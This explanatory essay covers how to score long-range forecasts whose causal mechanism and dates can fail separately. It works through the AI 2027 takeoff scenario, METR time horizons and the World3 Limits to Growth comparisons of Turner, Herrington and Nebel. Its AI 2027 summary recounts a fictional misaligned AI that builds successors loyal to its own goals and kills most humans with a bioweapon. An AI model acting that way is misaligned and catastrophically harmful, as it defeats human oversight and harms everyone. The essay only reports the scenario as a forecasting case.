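# How to score AI takeoff scenarios when timing and mechanism can fail separately

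## What a takeoff scenario claims and the two ways it can fail

An AI takeoff scenario describes one possible future in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding human ability. It combines a mechanism and a schedule. The mechanism is the causal links the scenario relies on, for example that automated coding speeds up AI research. The schedule is the dates the authors give for events. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Events may arrive three years late for exactly the reasons the authors gave, or on time for reasons they never considered. A reader who asks only whether the scenario "came true" will miss this difference.

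### AI 2027

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. He worked with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

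Lifland retold the plot in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Until the end of 2026, AI systems mostly get better at coding, and by early 2026 AI software progress is already 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. Early in 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all of its coding, and China steals the weights of its model (the learned numbers that make up the system). Better AI then speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Within about a year of automating its coding, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

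That loop runs on software. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, attributes the gains mainly to using computing power more efficiently and less to adding more of it. A better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production. The scenario relies heavily on this loop. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a critique of the scenario, cites the team's own estimate that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take 3.4 years if humans did the research without AI. The scenario fits that step, and the rest of the progress to superintelligence, into about a year. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, limits how much a job speeds up when only one part of it gets faster. If coding takes half of a research project's time, infinitely fast coding can at most double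 the project's pace. This kind of objection concerns the mechanism, so its strength would be the same if the scenario were set in 2035.

The story splits in late 2027, after OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues its own goals. A committee of company and government people votes on whether to keep racing China. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, the AI builds successors loyal to its own goals, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and the new systems turn out to be aligned. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving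 alignment in a few months, but could not come up with one they found realistic.

*AI 2027* predicts less than a literal reading suggests. Its authors wrote that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. Alexander, announcing the project in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, said that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland said they wrote what they thought most likely for the broad course of events, such as misalignment and government involvement. Much of the detail was there to make the story concrete. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI ends up with.

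They also could not simply have written down the most likely event for each month. Lifland's example was a shock with a 3% chance of occurring in any given month. A list of each month's most likely event would leave it out, yet the chance of at least one such shock over three years is about two in three. A fair scorer therefore cannot go through a scenario line by line and count misses. The causal links and the main dates deserve a score, but the choice of a bioweapon over some other weapon probably does not.

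### Milestones and the time horizon

Three milestones recur in the debate about *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project defines two of them by what a company would prefer to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a leading AI company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep all its human software engineers. The test for a Superhuman AI Researcher is stricter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, not only AI research.

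The 2025 scenario used a slightly different first milestone, the "superhuman coder", which had to match the best human coder while being faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger. Anyone who checks the scenario's date for a superhuman coder against the arrival of an Automated Coder therefore applies an easier test than the authors set.

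No company is likely to carry out the firing experiment, so forecasters need something they can measure along the way. They have most often used the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators pay skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and record how long each task takes. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

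The horizon measures task difficulty. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended, but agents usually finish much faster than the humans did. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project.

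METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the best models of the day at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the horizon had reached about a human work week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, with longer tasks added, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

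Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, which is one reason the *AI 2027* team has added other measures. The time horizon can show whether a scenario's capabilities are arriving on schedule, but not whether they are speeding up research.

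### Four cases

A takeoff scenario might forecast that automated coding will double the pace of AI research in 2027. The mechanism (automated coding) and the timing (2027) can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Mechanism | Schedule | Example | What a policymaker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The pace doubles in 2027 because AI does the coding | Follow the plan on the dates in the scenario |
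| Right | Wrong | The pace doubles because AI does the coding, but in 2030 | Keep the plan and move the dates |
| Wrong | Right | The pace doubles in 2027 because companies bought far more chips | Act now, with different measures |
| Wrong | Wrong | AI does the coding by 2029, but research goes no faster because experiments wait for chips | Stop planning around this scenario |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong, because the scenario appears to have succeeded. A government that trusted the scenario might restrict the use of AI in AI research, when the growth came from buying more chips and the useful controls were on chips and data centres. It would also misjudge what comes next, because a loop in which AI improves AI can keep accelerating, whereas growth that depends on purchases slows when money or electricity runs short.

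In the second row the danger was real, so it would be a mistake to relax when the date passes. A plan that takes effect when a measured event occurs, such as a given level of automation inside AI companies, works better when the dates are wrong than one that takes effect on a fixed day, including when events come early. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten. By his account, a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda had not happened at all by 2025. Changing the dates would correct the first two forecasts but not the third. Even the first two show only that Kokotajlo foresaw the events, not whether he had their causes right.

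The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates both earlier and later while keeping the same causal chain. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported a unanimous forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Parts of one scenario can also run at different speeds. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while the November estimate put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

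### The trouble with "right, but too early"

When a forecast date passes and the predicted events have not happened, a late scenario and a false one can look the same. The forecaster then has an incentive to say that only the timing was off. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting and scoring political experts' predictions, found that the experts often said this. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defences that experts used after a failed forecast. One was that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong. Others were that an unlikely outside shock had intervened, that the predicted outcome had nearly happened, and that they had made the right mistake given the stakes.

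These defences let experts keep beliefs they should have revised. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their views with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. He called experts who reason from one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". After a forecast failed, hedgehogs moved 19% of the prescribed distance and foxes 59%. After a success, hedgehogs moved 80%. A theory of takeoff built on a single feedback loop is the sort of big idea that can encourage this uneven updating, and so is the opposite theory, that the loop will stall. A sceptic whose predicted slowdown doesn't arrive can blame the timing as easily as Kokotajlo can.

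Some forecasts really are right except that the event comes later than predicted, so rejecting every such plea would be too harsh. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, it helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large allowances closed their accuracy gap with the foxes. His findings are also less critical of experts than their reputation suggests. In *Long range subjective probability*, which returns to questions he had put to experts in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and his co-authors complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

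A forecaster earns credit for a takeoff scenario's mechanism only through evidence named in advance. Before the predicted date arrives, forecasters write down what they would expect to see if the mechanism were working slowly, and what they would expect if it were not working at all. For example, they might agree that the link from coding to research has failed if AI does nearly all the coding at a company for a year and the company's research goes no faster, regardless of the date. If research does speed up, and a comparison chosen beforehand shows that the gain came from AI, they get credit for the link even if this happens in 2031, though they still lose marks for the date.

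Marks of this kind need a method that does not reward overstating confidence. Suppose a forecaster receives as many points as the percentage she gave to the outcome that occurred, and she believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she can expect 58 points on average (70 points seven times in ten, and 30 points the other three). If she reports 100%, she can expect 70 points, so this method rewards exaggeration. A proper scoring rule gives her the best expected score when she reports the probability she believes, and the usual ones do this by heavily penalizing confident mistakes. Statisticians also use such rules to compare methods, as Fithian did in testing his time-horizon estimates.

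Takeoff scenarios are too recent to show how well this sort of checking works over the long run, but researchers have been checking an older model, World3, for decades. World3 is the computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on whether economic growth could continue on a finite planet. Researchers have compared its curves with data and argued over whether a good match means that the model had the causes right.

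## How World3's runs have been checked against data

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3 for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The model simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. The team set its parameters so that it roughly matched history up to 1970, then ran it forward under different assumptions about resources, technology and policy. Each simulation is called a run, and later researchers have mostly asked which run the world is following.

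### How the model produces a collapse

World3 uses only world totals and averages, so it has no countries and no gap between rich and poor. Its sectors are population, industry, agriculture, resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, such as people, machinery or farmland, and flows that increase or reduce them. Equations link the sectors. When industry grows, for instance, it uses up resources faster and pollutes more, but it also supplies farms with more machinery.

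Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later have children of their own, and factories make the machinery for more factories. Population grows exponentially as long as births exceed deaths, and industrial capital does the same as long as investment exceeds wear.

Resources limit this growth through the capital needed to extract them. World3 has a single stock for all minerals and fossil fuels. According to Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock is left, because the remaining deposits are poorer and harder to reach. Capital used for extraction cannot replace worn-out factories, so industry shrinks while plenty of resources are still in the ground. Pollution does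 little harm at first. At 40 times its 1970 level, it shortens average life expectancy by 10%, and beyond that the damage accelerates.

Growth in World3 could level off without a collapse if people noticed the limits at once and responded. But the signals come late. Pollution may take decades to reduce harvests or shorten lives, and meanwhile the economy grows past the level that the planet can support, which the authors call overshoot. The growing economy also erodes farmland and uses up resources, so the sustainable level may be lower by the time the correction comes.

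### The four runs

The "standard run" of the 1972 book, now usually called business as usual (BAU), attracts the most attention. It keeps the relationships of 1900–1970 unchanged. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) sets out its turning points. The resource stock falls below half early in this century, and industrial output per person starts to drop in about 2015. Farms then get fewer inputs, and health and education services decline. The death rate rises from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population falls by roughly half a billion per decade. The 1972 book says readers should not take its graphs as exact predictions for particular years.

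Researchers have compared three other runs with data.

| Run | What it changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| BAU2 | Doubles BAU's resources | Industry grows about 20 years longer, then pollution damages farmland and health, and population falls |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | Adds recycling, cleaner industry and higher crop yields | Collapse late in the century (1972 version) or a moderate decline (2004 version) |
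| Stabilized world (SW) | Adds smaller families, a limit on industrial output and more spending on services to CT's technology | Population and living standards level off |

CT differs between the two versions of the model. In the 1972 version, resources were effectively unlimited and pollution fell to a quarter of its 1970 rate. The 2004 book is based on a revised model, World3-03, in which new technology costs money and takes 20 years to spread. The expense causes CT's later decline. Anyone who concludes that the world is following CT therefore has to say which version they mean.

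### Measuring the fit

Turner used three measures of fit. He calculated how far a run was from the data in the final year, how far its rate of change was from the observed rate, and how large the gaps were over the whole period. For the whole period he used the normalized root mean square deviation, or NRMSD:

NRMSD = √(average of (run − data)²) ÷ (average of data)

At every five-year step, the scorer subtracts the observed value from the run's value and squares the gap. The square root of the average squared gap, divided by the average observed value, gives the NRMSD. Here is an invented series:

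| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Run | 100 | 112 | 122 | 118 |

The gaps are 0, 2, 2 and −12. Their squares are 0, 4, 4 and 144, which average 38. The square root of 38 is about 6.2, and dividing that by the data's average of 115 gives 5.4%. Turner treated anything up to 20% as within the uncertainty of the model and the data, so this run passes. It also passes on its final value, which is 9% too low.

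Yet the run has started to fall, losing 4 points in the last five years while the data gained 10. Its rate of change is therefore off by −140%, far outside Turner's tolerance of 50%. BAU's most important prediction is that growth will reverse, and a good average fit over several decades can hide that the reversal has not happened. The rate of change shows this better, but it uses only two dates and can change a lot when new data arrive.

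### Turner's comparisons

Turner, of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the BAU, CT and SW runs from the 1972 version with data for 1970 to 2000. He left out earlier years because the model's developers had used them for calibration. He scaled most of the data to match the model in 1970, so he mainly tested how much each quantity had grown since then. The table shows how far each run was above or below the data in 2000.

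| Variable | Data used | BAU | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN figures | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | UN figures | 15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | UN figures | 40% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources remaining | Energy resources, high and low estimates | −25% to −5% | 0% to 30% | −10% to 20% |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | −5% to 30% | 35% to 80% | 45% to 90% |
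| Food per person | Calories supplied | −5% | 100% | 25% |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air | 15% | −55% | −55% |

BAU came closest overall. Its NRMSD was below 20% for every variable except the death rate. Its rate of change was less accurate, missing by more than 50% for deaths, resources and pollution. BAU matched population exactly, but this was partly luck, because it overestimated both births and deaths and the errors cancelled out.

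CT matched population just as well and was closer on births and deaths. Its overall fit was worse because it had twice as much food per person as the real world and less than half the pollution. This is good evidence that the world had not adopted the technology CT assumes, but much weaker evidence for BAU's collapse, because the economy was still growing in every run in 2000. Turner thought the match gave the model "a degree of validation", but accepted that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or reliable knowledge of the thresholds that trigger it.

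Turner published updates in 2012 and 2014, the second drawing heavily on the first. The 2014 paper extended the comparison to 2010 and again found the business-as-usual (BAU) run closest to the data. This time he compared the curves by eye, because he expected new fit statistics to change little. His industrial data stopped in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. CO2 was rising somewhat more slowly than pollution in the BAU run. Growth in industrial output per person had slowed, which he considered consistent with an approaching peak. He warned that the early stages of collapse could come within a decade or might already have begun. However, slower growth would also be consistent with a much later peak or a plateau.

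Turner also looked for direct evidence of the link between depletion and capital. He used oil's energy return on investment, the energy obtained divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If oil industry machinery uses about as much energy per unit of capital as other machinery, the share of capital needed for extraction is roughly one divided by this return. Estimated returns of 10 to 20 gave a share of 5–10%, close to what World3 assumes when half the resource stock has been used. The agreement is useful, but it covers only the point before the share rises steeply, and that steep rise makes industrial output fall in BAU.

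In another test he let extraction stay cheap until only about a tenth of the resources remained, as improved fracking might allow. Growth resumed after a pause around 2015, but industrial output then fell rapidly in about 2030, faster than in BAU. The same mechanism could therefore still cause a collapse that comes one or two decades late. This explanation for the delay can be checked, because it applies only if extraction costs have in fact stayed low.

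### Herrington's comparison

Gaya Herrington made the next comparison using data available in 2019. She first presented it in her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), which Turner directed and which she wrote under an earlier surname, Branderhorst. She followed it with a journal article, *Update to limits to growth*, in 2021. She used World3-03, added BAU2 to Turner's three runs, and kept his measures and tolerances.

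She compared ten variables. The two new ones were human welfare, measured by the UN's Human Development Index, and humanity's demands on nature, measured by the ecological footprint. She used several proxies for some of the older variables. For industry she used an index of production and gross fixed capital formation, which is investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure. For services she used health spending, education spending and an index of schooling. She used CO2 and plastic for pollution, and fossil fuels and a group of 21 metals for resources. Most series ended between 2016 and 2018, but food ended in 2013.

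All four runs fitted most variables well, which made it hard to choose between them. The runs in World3-03 stay close together until about 2020, so earlier data is little help in telling which one the world is following. Herrington counted how often each run came closest. A run got a point only if at least one proxy was within tolerance on all the measures, and tied runs each got a point. The Branderhorst thesis includes the results for World3-03, a repeat using the 1972 version, and a count for Turner's 2014 comparison.

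| Comparison | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW | No run close enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 1972 version | 6 | not included | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 version | 3 | not included | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, World3-03 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Herrington had expected BAU to fit the data best but concluded that BAU2 and CT were the closest. She did not claim to know which of the two was better. CT scored one more point than BAU2 because its rate of change for welfare was off by 42%, within the 50% limit, while BAU2's was off by 66%. She also relaxed her rule for industrial output, giving BAU2 and CT a point although their rates of change were off by 64% and 62%. She warned that a few more years of data could change the order.

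BAU2 ends in collapse and CT in a moderate decline. Herrington's data show that BAU was no longer the closest fit, but they cannot show whether collapse or moderate decline is more likely.

### Why the results differ

The new model version is an obvious possible explanation. It had been recalibrated with later data, and Herrington scaled many of her series to match it in 1990, where Turner had mostly used 1970. That left less time for the runs and the data to diverge. She also had BAU2 to choose from, which Turner did not.

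But the version cannot be the whole explanation. When she repeated the comparison with the 1972 version and Turner's three runs, BAU was still no longer the best fit. Newer data, different proxies or both must have contributed. She changed them together, so the repeat cannot separate their effects.

BAU scored worse over the longer period because its turning points were getting close. In World3-03, BAU's industrial output per person was within 20% of the data on both proxies, but its direction was wrong. Its rate of change was off by −123% compared with fixed capital formation. A score of −100% would mean the run had stopped growing, so BAU was already falling while investment per person was still rising. BAU2 and CT, whose peaks come later, did better. It was beginning to be possible to test BAU's schedule against the data, which it had not been in 2000.

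Resources may be even more important. In Turner's comparison, the 1972 BAU run had 5–25% less of its resources left than the data indicated. In Herrington's repeat, the shortfall was 27–45%, depending on the estimate. Depletion causes BAU's collapse, so this error concerns the mechanism as well as the date. A count that gives resources and the birth rate one point each does not reflect this difference.

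### How a proxy can decide the result

World3's pollution variable represents all pollutants from industry or farming that spread globally, last for decades and harm people or crops. Nobody measures that total. Turner used CO2 as a proxy because it met these conditions and had a long, reliable record. He first subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly the concentration in 1900, because World3 starts with no pollution in that year. The remainder grew to 2.7 times its 1970 level by 2000, close to BAU's increase of just over three times. The total concentration rose by a far smaller percentage, so the match depends on the subtraction as well as on the choice of CO2.

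In Herrington's repeat with the 1972 version, the choice of pollutant changed which run was closer to the data. Against plastic, BAU's pollution was 21% too low and CT's was 70% too low, so BAU was closer. Against CO2, BAU's was 78% too high and CT's was 44% too low, so CT was closer, though neither run was within the 20% tolerance for CO2.

For resources, which run fits better depends on how much coal is counted in the original stock of fuel. Turner looked only at energy and assumed that other minerals would never run short, which favoured the book's critics. His low estimate of the original stock, 60,000 exajoules, left out most coal on the assumption that environmental concerns would keep it in the ground. His high estimate, 150,000 exajoules, was based mainly on coal. By 2000 the world had used roughly 14,000 exajoules, which left 76% of the low estimate or 91% of the high one. BAU was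 about 5% below the low figure, while CT followed the high one closely.

Herrington's resource comparison has a further problem. The Branderhorst thesis gives BAU and BAU2 the same curve for the fraction of resources remaining, because both start at 100% in 1900. But BAU2 starts with twice the stock. Using 40 units leaves 60% of a stock of 100 and 80% of a stock of 200. The curves should therefore separate as resources are used, which ought to make this variable one of the best for telling the two runs apart.

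Even a sensible proxy can follow a different curve from the variable it stands for. Literacy cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must slow, whereas electricity use per person has no such ceiling. BAU's value for services in 2000 was 5% too low against one of Turner's proxies and 30% too high against another.

### Where the data stand in 2026

The most recent comparison is Berndt Warm's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), a guest post on a blog about collapse. Warm started from the parameters in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023), which moved most of the model's peaks a few years later. With these parameters, World3 projects a slump in industrial output by 2025. Warm used motor vehicle production as a proxy for industry and found no slump. Production peaked in 2017 and reached another peak in 2025, helped a little by subsidies for electric vehicles.

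He then raised one input, the original stock of fossil fuels, from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, the value at which the model best matched vehicle production. Because he chose the input to produce this match, the match doesn't test the model. When he estimated the stock separately, from the trend in fuel production over time, he got about 1.8 trillion tonnes. He thought the world was near its industrial peak but admitted that vehicle production could still fit any of three stock sizes, depending on what happens in 2026–2028. Vehicle production is also a narrow proxy for world industry.

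| BAU turning point (1972 version) | Approximate date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per person starts to fall | 2015 | Investment per person kept growing in Herrington's data, and vehicle production showed no slump in 2025 |
| Death rate starts to rise | 2020 | It rose during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Population starts to fall | 2030 | Population is still growing, but more slowly since about 2017 |

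On this evidence, the industrial downturn in the 1972 version of BAU is about a decade late, if it happens at all. Food has not clearly declined either. Warm's figures show no decline in cereals or meat up to 2023, though fish and seafood may have slipped after 2018. The World3-03 version of BAU is harder to rule out, because its living standards stop rising around 2020 and start to fall sharply only around 2030.

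The death rate rose in 2020, the same year it starts rising in BAU. In World3, the rise results from a shortage of food and health services caused by industrial decline. The actual rise was caused by a new virus, which the model does not include, so the matching date does not support BAU's mechanism.

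## What a close fit leaves open about cause

The death rate rose in 2020, as in the BAU run, but for a different reason. Such a coincidence is easy to spot when it involves one variable and one year. A match that lasts for decades looks more convincing, but it can also leave the cause open. Herrington wrote in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately that far ahead. In her comparison, however, all four runs fitted most variables well, even though they make different assumptions and end differently.

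### The divergence date

Data can favour one scenario over another only where the two predict different data. The divergence date is the date after which their predictions visibly differ. *AI 2027* has an obvious divergence date because its "race" and "slowdown" endings share a single story until late 2027. Nothing that happens before then can favour either ending. World3's runs separate gradually, mostly after 2020, and the data in the Branderhorst thesis had ended by then.

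Bayes' theorem shows why a longer match before that date doesn't help. New data multiply the odds between two explanations by this ratio:

probability of the data under the first explanation ÷ probability of the data under the second

If BAU2 and CT made the observed data equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them do not change, whether the data cover five years or fifty. The match does count against models that predicted something else, such as a halt to population growth in 1980. It therefore supports what World3's runs have in common, mainly several decades of growth. A forecast that extended the trends of 1970 would probably have gained much of the same support.

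The divergence date depends on how accurately people can measure the variable. Suppose industry grows at 2% a year in one run and 3% in another, from the same starting point. If the data could be wrong by 20%, the tolerance Turner and Herrington used, the gap between the runs takes about 19 years to exceed the error. With an error of 5%, it takes five years.

Whether two runs can be told apart also depends on the variable. BAU and BAU2 have similar industrial output until BAU's peak, but the share of industrial capital that goes to extraction diverges earlier. By the time that share reaches 60% in BAU, the same consumption would have left BAU2 with 62.5% of its resources and an extraction share of only 5%. A researcher who tracked this share could tell the two runs apart before industrial output began to fall in either.

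### Two causes of collapse

In the World3 model, depletion in the BAU scenario and pollution in the BAU2 scenario produce main curves of the same shape, with a long rise, a peak and a steep fall. Hayes (2012), who translated World3 into JavaScript, reports in *Computation and the Human Predicament* that the collapse is even harsher in BAU2.

A government that saw only the fall in output would not know whether depletion or pollution had caused it. New mineral deposits would help if the cause were depletion, but would make things worse if it were pollution, because industry could go on polluting.

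A downturn can also have a cause that the model leaves out. In the mid-1970s Dennis Meadows pointed to the energy crisis, famine and new cartels as developments that few people would have believed three years earlier, and said nothing had changed the basic ideas of *The Limits to Growth*. The New York Review of Books objected that the shortages of food and oil had almost nothing to do with the difficulties the book described. Oil exporters had cut supplies for political reasons while they still had plenty of oil in the ground.

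### Nebel's recalibration

Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues at TH Köln, a German university of applied sciences, asked which changes to World3-03's parameters would make it match the data better. They opened 35 parameters to adjustment and left out quantities that people had already observed, such as the population in 1900. A computer program then searched for better values in four steps:

1. Start from the values in BAU2.
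2. Take one parameter, divide the range from 50% to 150% of its value into 60 steps, and run the whole model at each step.
3. Keep the value that gives the lowest total deviation from the data, then go on to the next parameter.
4. After a full round, search again in a narrower range around each best value, or in a wider one if the best value lay at the edge.

The total deviation combines the NRMSDs of eight variables over the last 50 years, or 30 for services. Population has a weight of 1; food, welfare and the ecological footprint each have 0.7; and the other four each have 0.5 because their data are less reliable. The total fell 18%, from 0.3318 for BAU to 0.2719, with most of the reduction in the first 20 rounds.

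| Variable | BAU | BAU2 | Recalibrated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

These figures are not comparable with Turner's. For industry, food, pollution, resources and services, Nebel's team compared yearly rates of change instead of levels, because the model and the data use different units. A deviation of 1.11 for food means the typical error was larger than the average growth rate.

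The total fit improved, with the largest gains in industry, pollution and services. But food and resources fit slightly worse than in BAU, and the deviation for welfare doubled. The result for resources matters most, because resource depletion still causes the collapse in the recalibrated run.

In the new run, food and population peak higher and a few years later than in BAU. Industrial output also peaks higher, but slightly earlier. Pollution peaks about 50 years later. Nebel's team concluded that the model shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion. They also admitted that the cause of a real-world collapse was unclear, because resources and pollution are the two sectors with the least accurate data.

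### A late schedule or a flexible model

The case for a sound mechanism with a late schedule is that the chosen fit and every alternative the team tried ended in overshoot and collapse. The search began with BAU2's doubled stock of resources and settled on 1.3 times BAU's, though it could have raised the stock until the collapse disappeared from this century.

Defenders of World3 had made a similar argument. *Global models and applied mathematics* (Castro and Jacovkis, 2015) cites a 1977 analysis that found the model very sensitive to small changes. According to the Branderhorst thesis, Turner repeated such critics' changes and confirmed that they could alter a run's course, but none prevented a collapse. On this view, the model is reliable about the pattern but not the dates.

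But the search also produced some odd values. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The share of people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The program kept that value because it lowered the total deviation. A parameter that takes an impossible value is probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

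The estimated stock of resources also depended on where the search began. The program ended slightly below BAU's stock when it started from that value. When it started from twice that stock, it ended between the two values, with a slightly better fit. Nebel's team acknowledged that the program may have stopped at a local minimum, a set of values that no small change improves even though a better set exists elsewhere. This is a serious weakness because the size of the stock largely determines when depletion starts to cause harm.

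The longer pollution delay of 116 years makes the model harder to test, because pollution released in 1970 would have its typical effect in about 2086. Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025), took the new curve to mean that early effects were milder and the delays longer than the original model assumed. He may be right, or the pollution link in the model may be too strong. Nebel's team suggested a third explanation, that CO2 is a poor proxy for all the pollutants World3 includes.

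With recalibrated parameters, World3's equations reproduce 50 years of growth somewhat better and still produce a collapse afterwards. That doesn't settle whether the model has a sound mechanism and a late schedule. Nebel's team said that the model's connections hold only for the rising part of the curves, since people and institutions would reorganize during a collapse. World models have missed such breaks before. Castro and Jacovkis recall that GLOBUS, a political and economic model, predicted in the 1980s that the political systems of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland would be more stable than Western Europe's.

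### Overfitting and held-out data

A model with more adjustable parameters can fit past data more closely, but it may also fit errors and accidents that won't recur, which is called overfitting. Suppose a quantity measures 10, 12, 13 and 16 in four successive years. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable parameters, passes through all four points exactly and predicts 24 for the fifth year. The best straight line, which has two, misses every point slightly and predicts 17.5. If the fifth value turns out to be 18, the cubic's forecast is off by 6 and the line's by only 0.5, even though the cubic fit the earlier data better.

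World3's modelers had a lot of freedom in choosing its numbers and equations. Hayes counted more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in about 150 equations. Only 33 of the equations describe stocks and flows, which have to balance. Population, for instance, can change only through births and deaths. The other equations can take almost any form. For example, World3 multiplies the effects of health care, food, crowding and pollution on life expectancy. Adding them would have been just as easy to program and could have given very different results.

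Researchers guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they didn't use to fit it. Nebel's team could have fitted the 35 parameters to data from 1970 to 2000 and then forecast the years after 2000. If the refitted model had beaten both BAU and a simple trend line in those years, the new values would have captured a pattern that continued beyond the fitting period. The team used the latest 50 years of data for fitting and reported no such test.

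By this standard, Turner's comparison with the data for 1970 to 2000 was better evidence than the recalibration, because the modellers had set their parameters beforehand. But testing their explanation of collapse requires held-out data from after the divergence date.

Nebel's model can now be tested, because it places collapse between 2024 and 2030. Vehicle production showed no slump by 2025, and Warm responded by raising the model's stock of fossil fuels. His revision may improve the model, but the earlier version's error still counts. Supporters have also changed how they describe such models. Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse*, says he always calls them qualitative illustrations and not predictions, then treats Nebel's curves as a guide to a collapse that may be close. If he wants credit for a collapse by 2030, he should accept a penalty if none occurs.

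### "Measurement without data"

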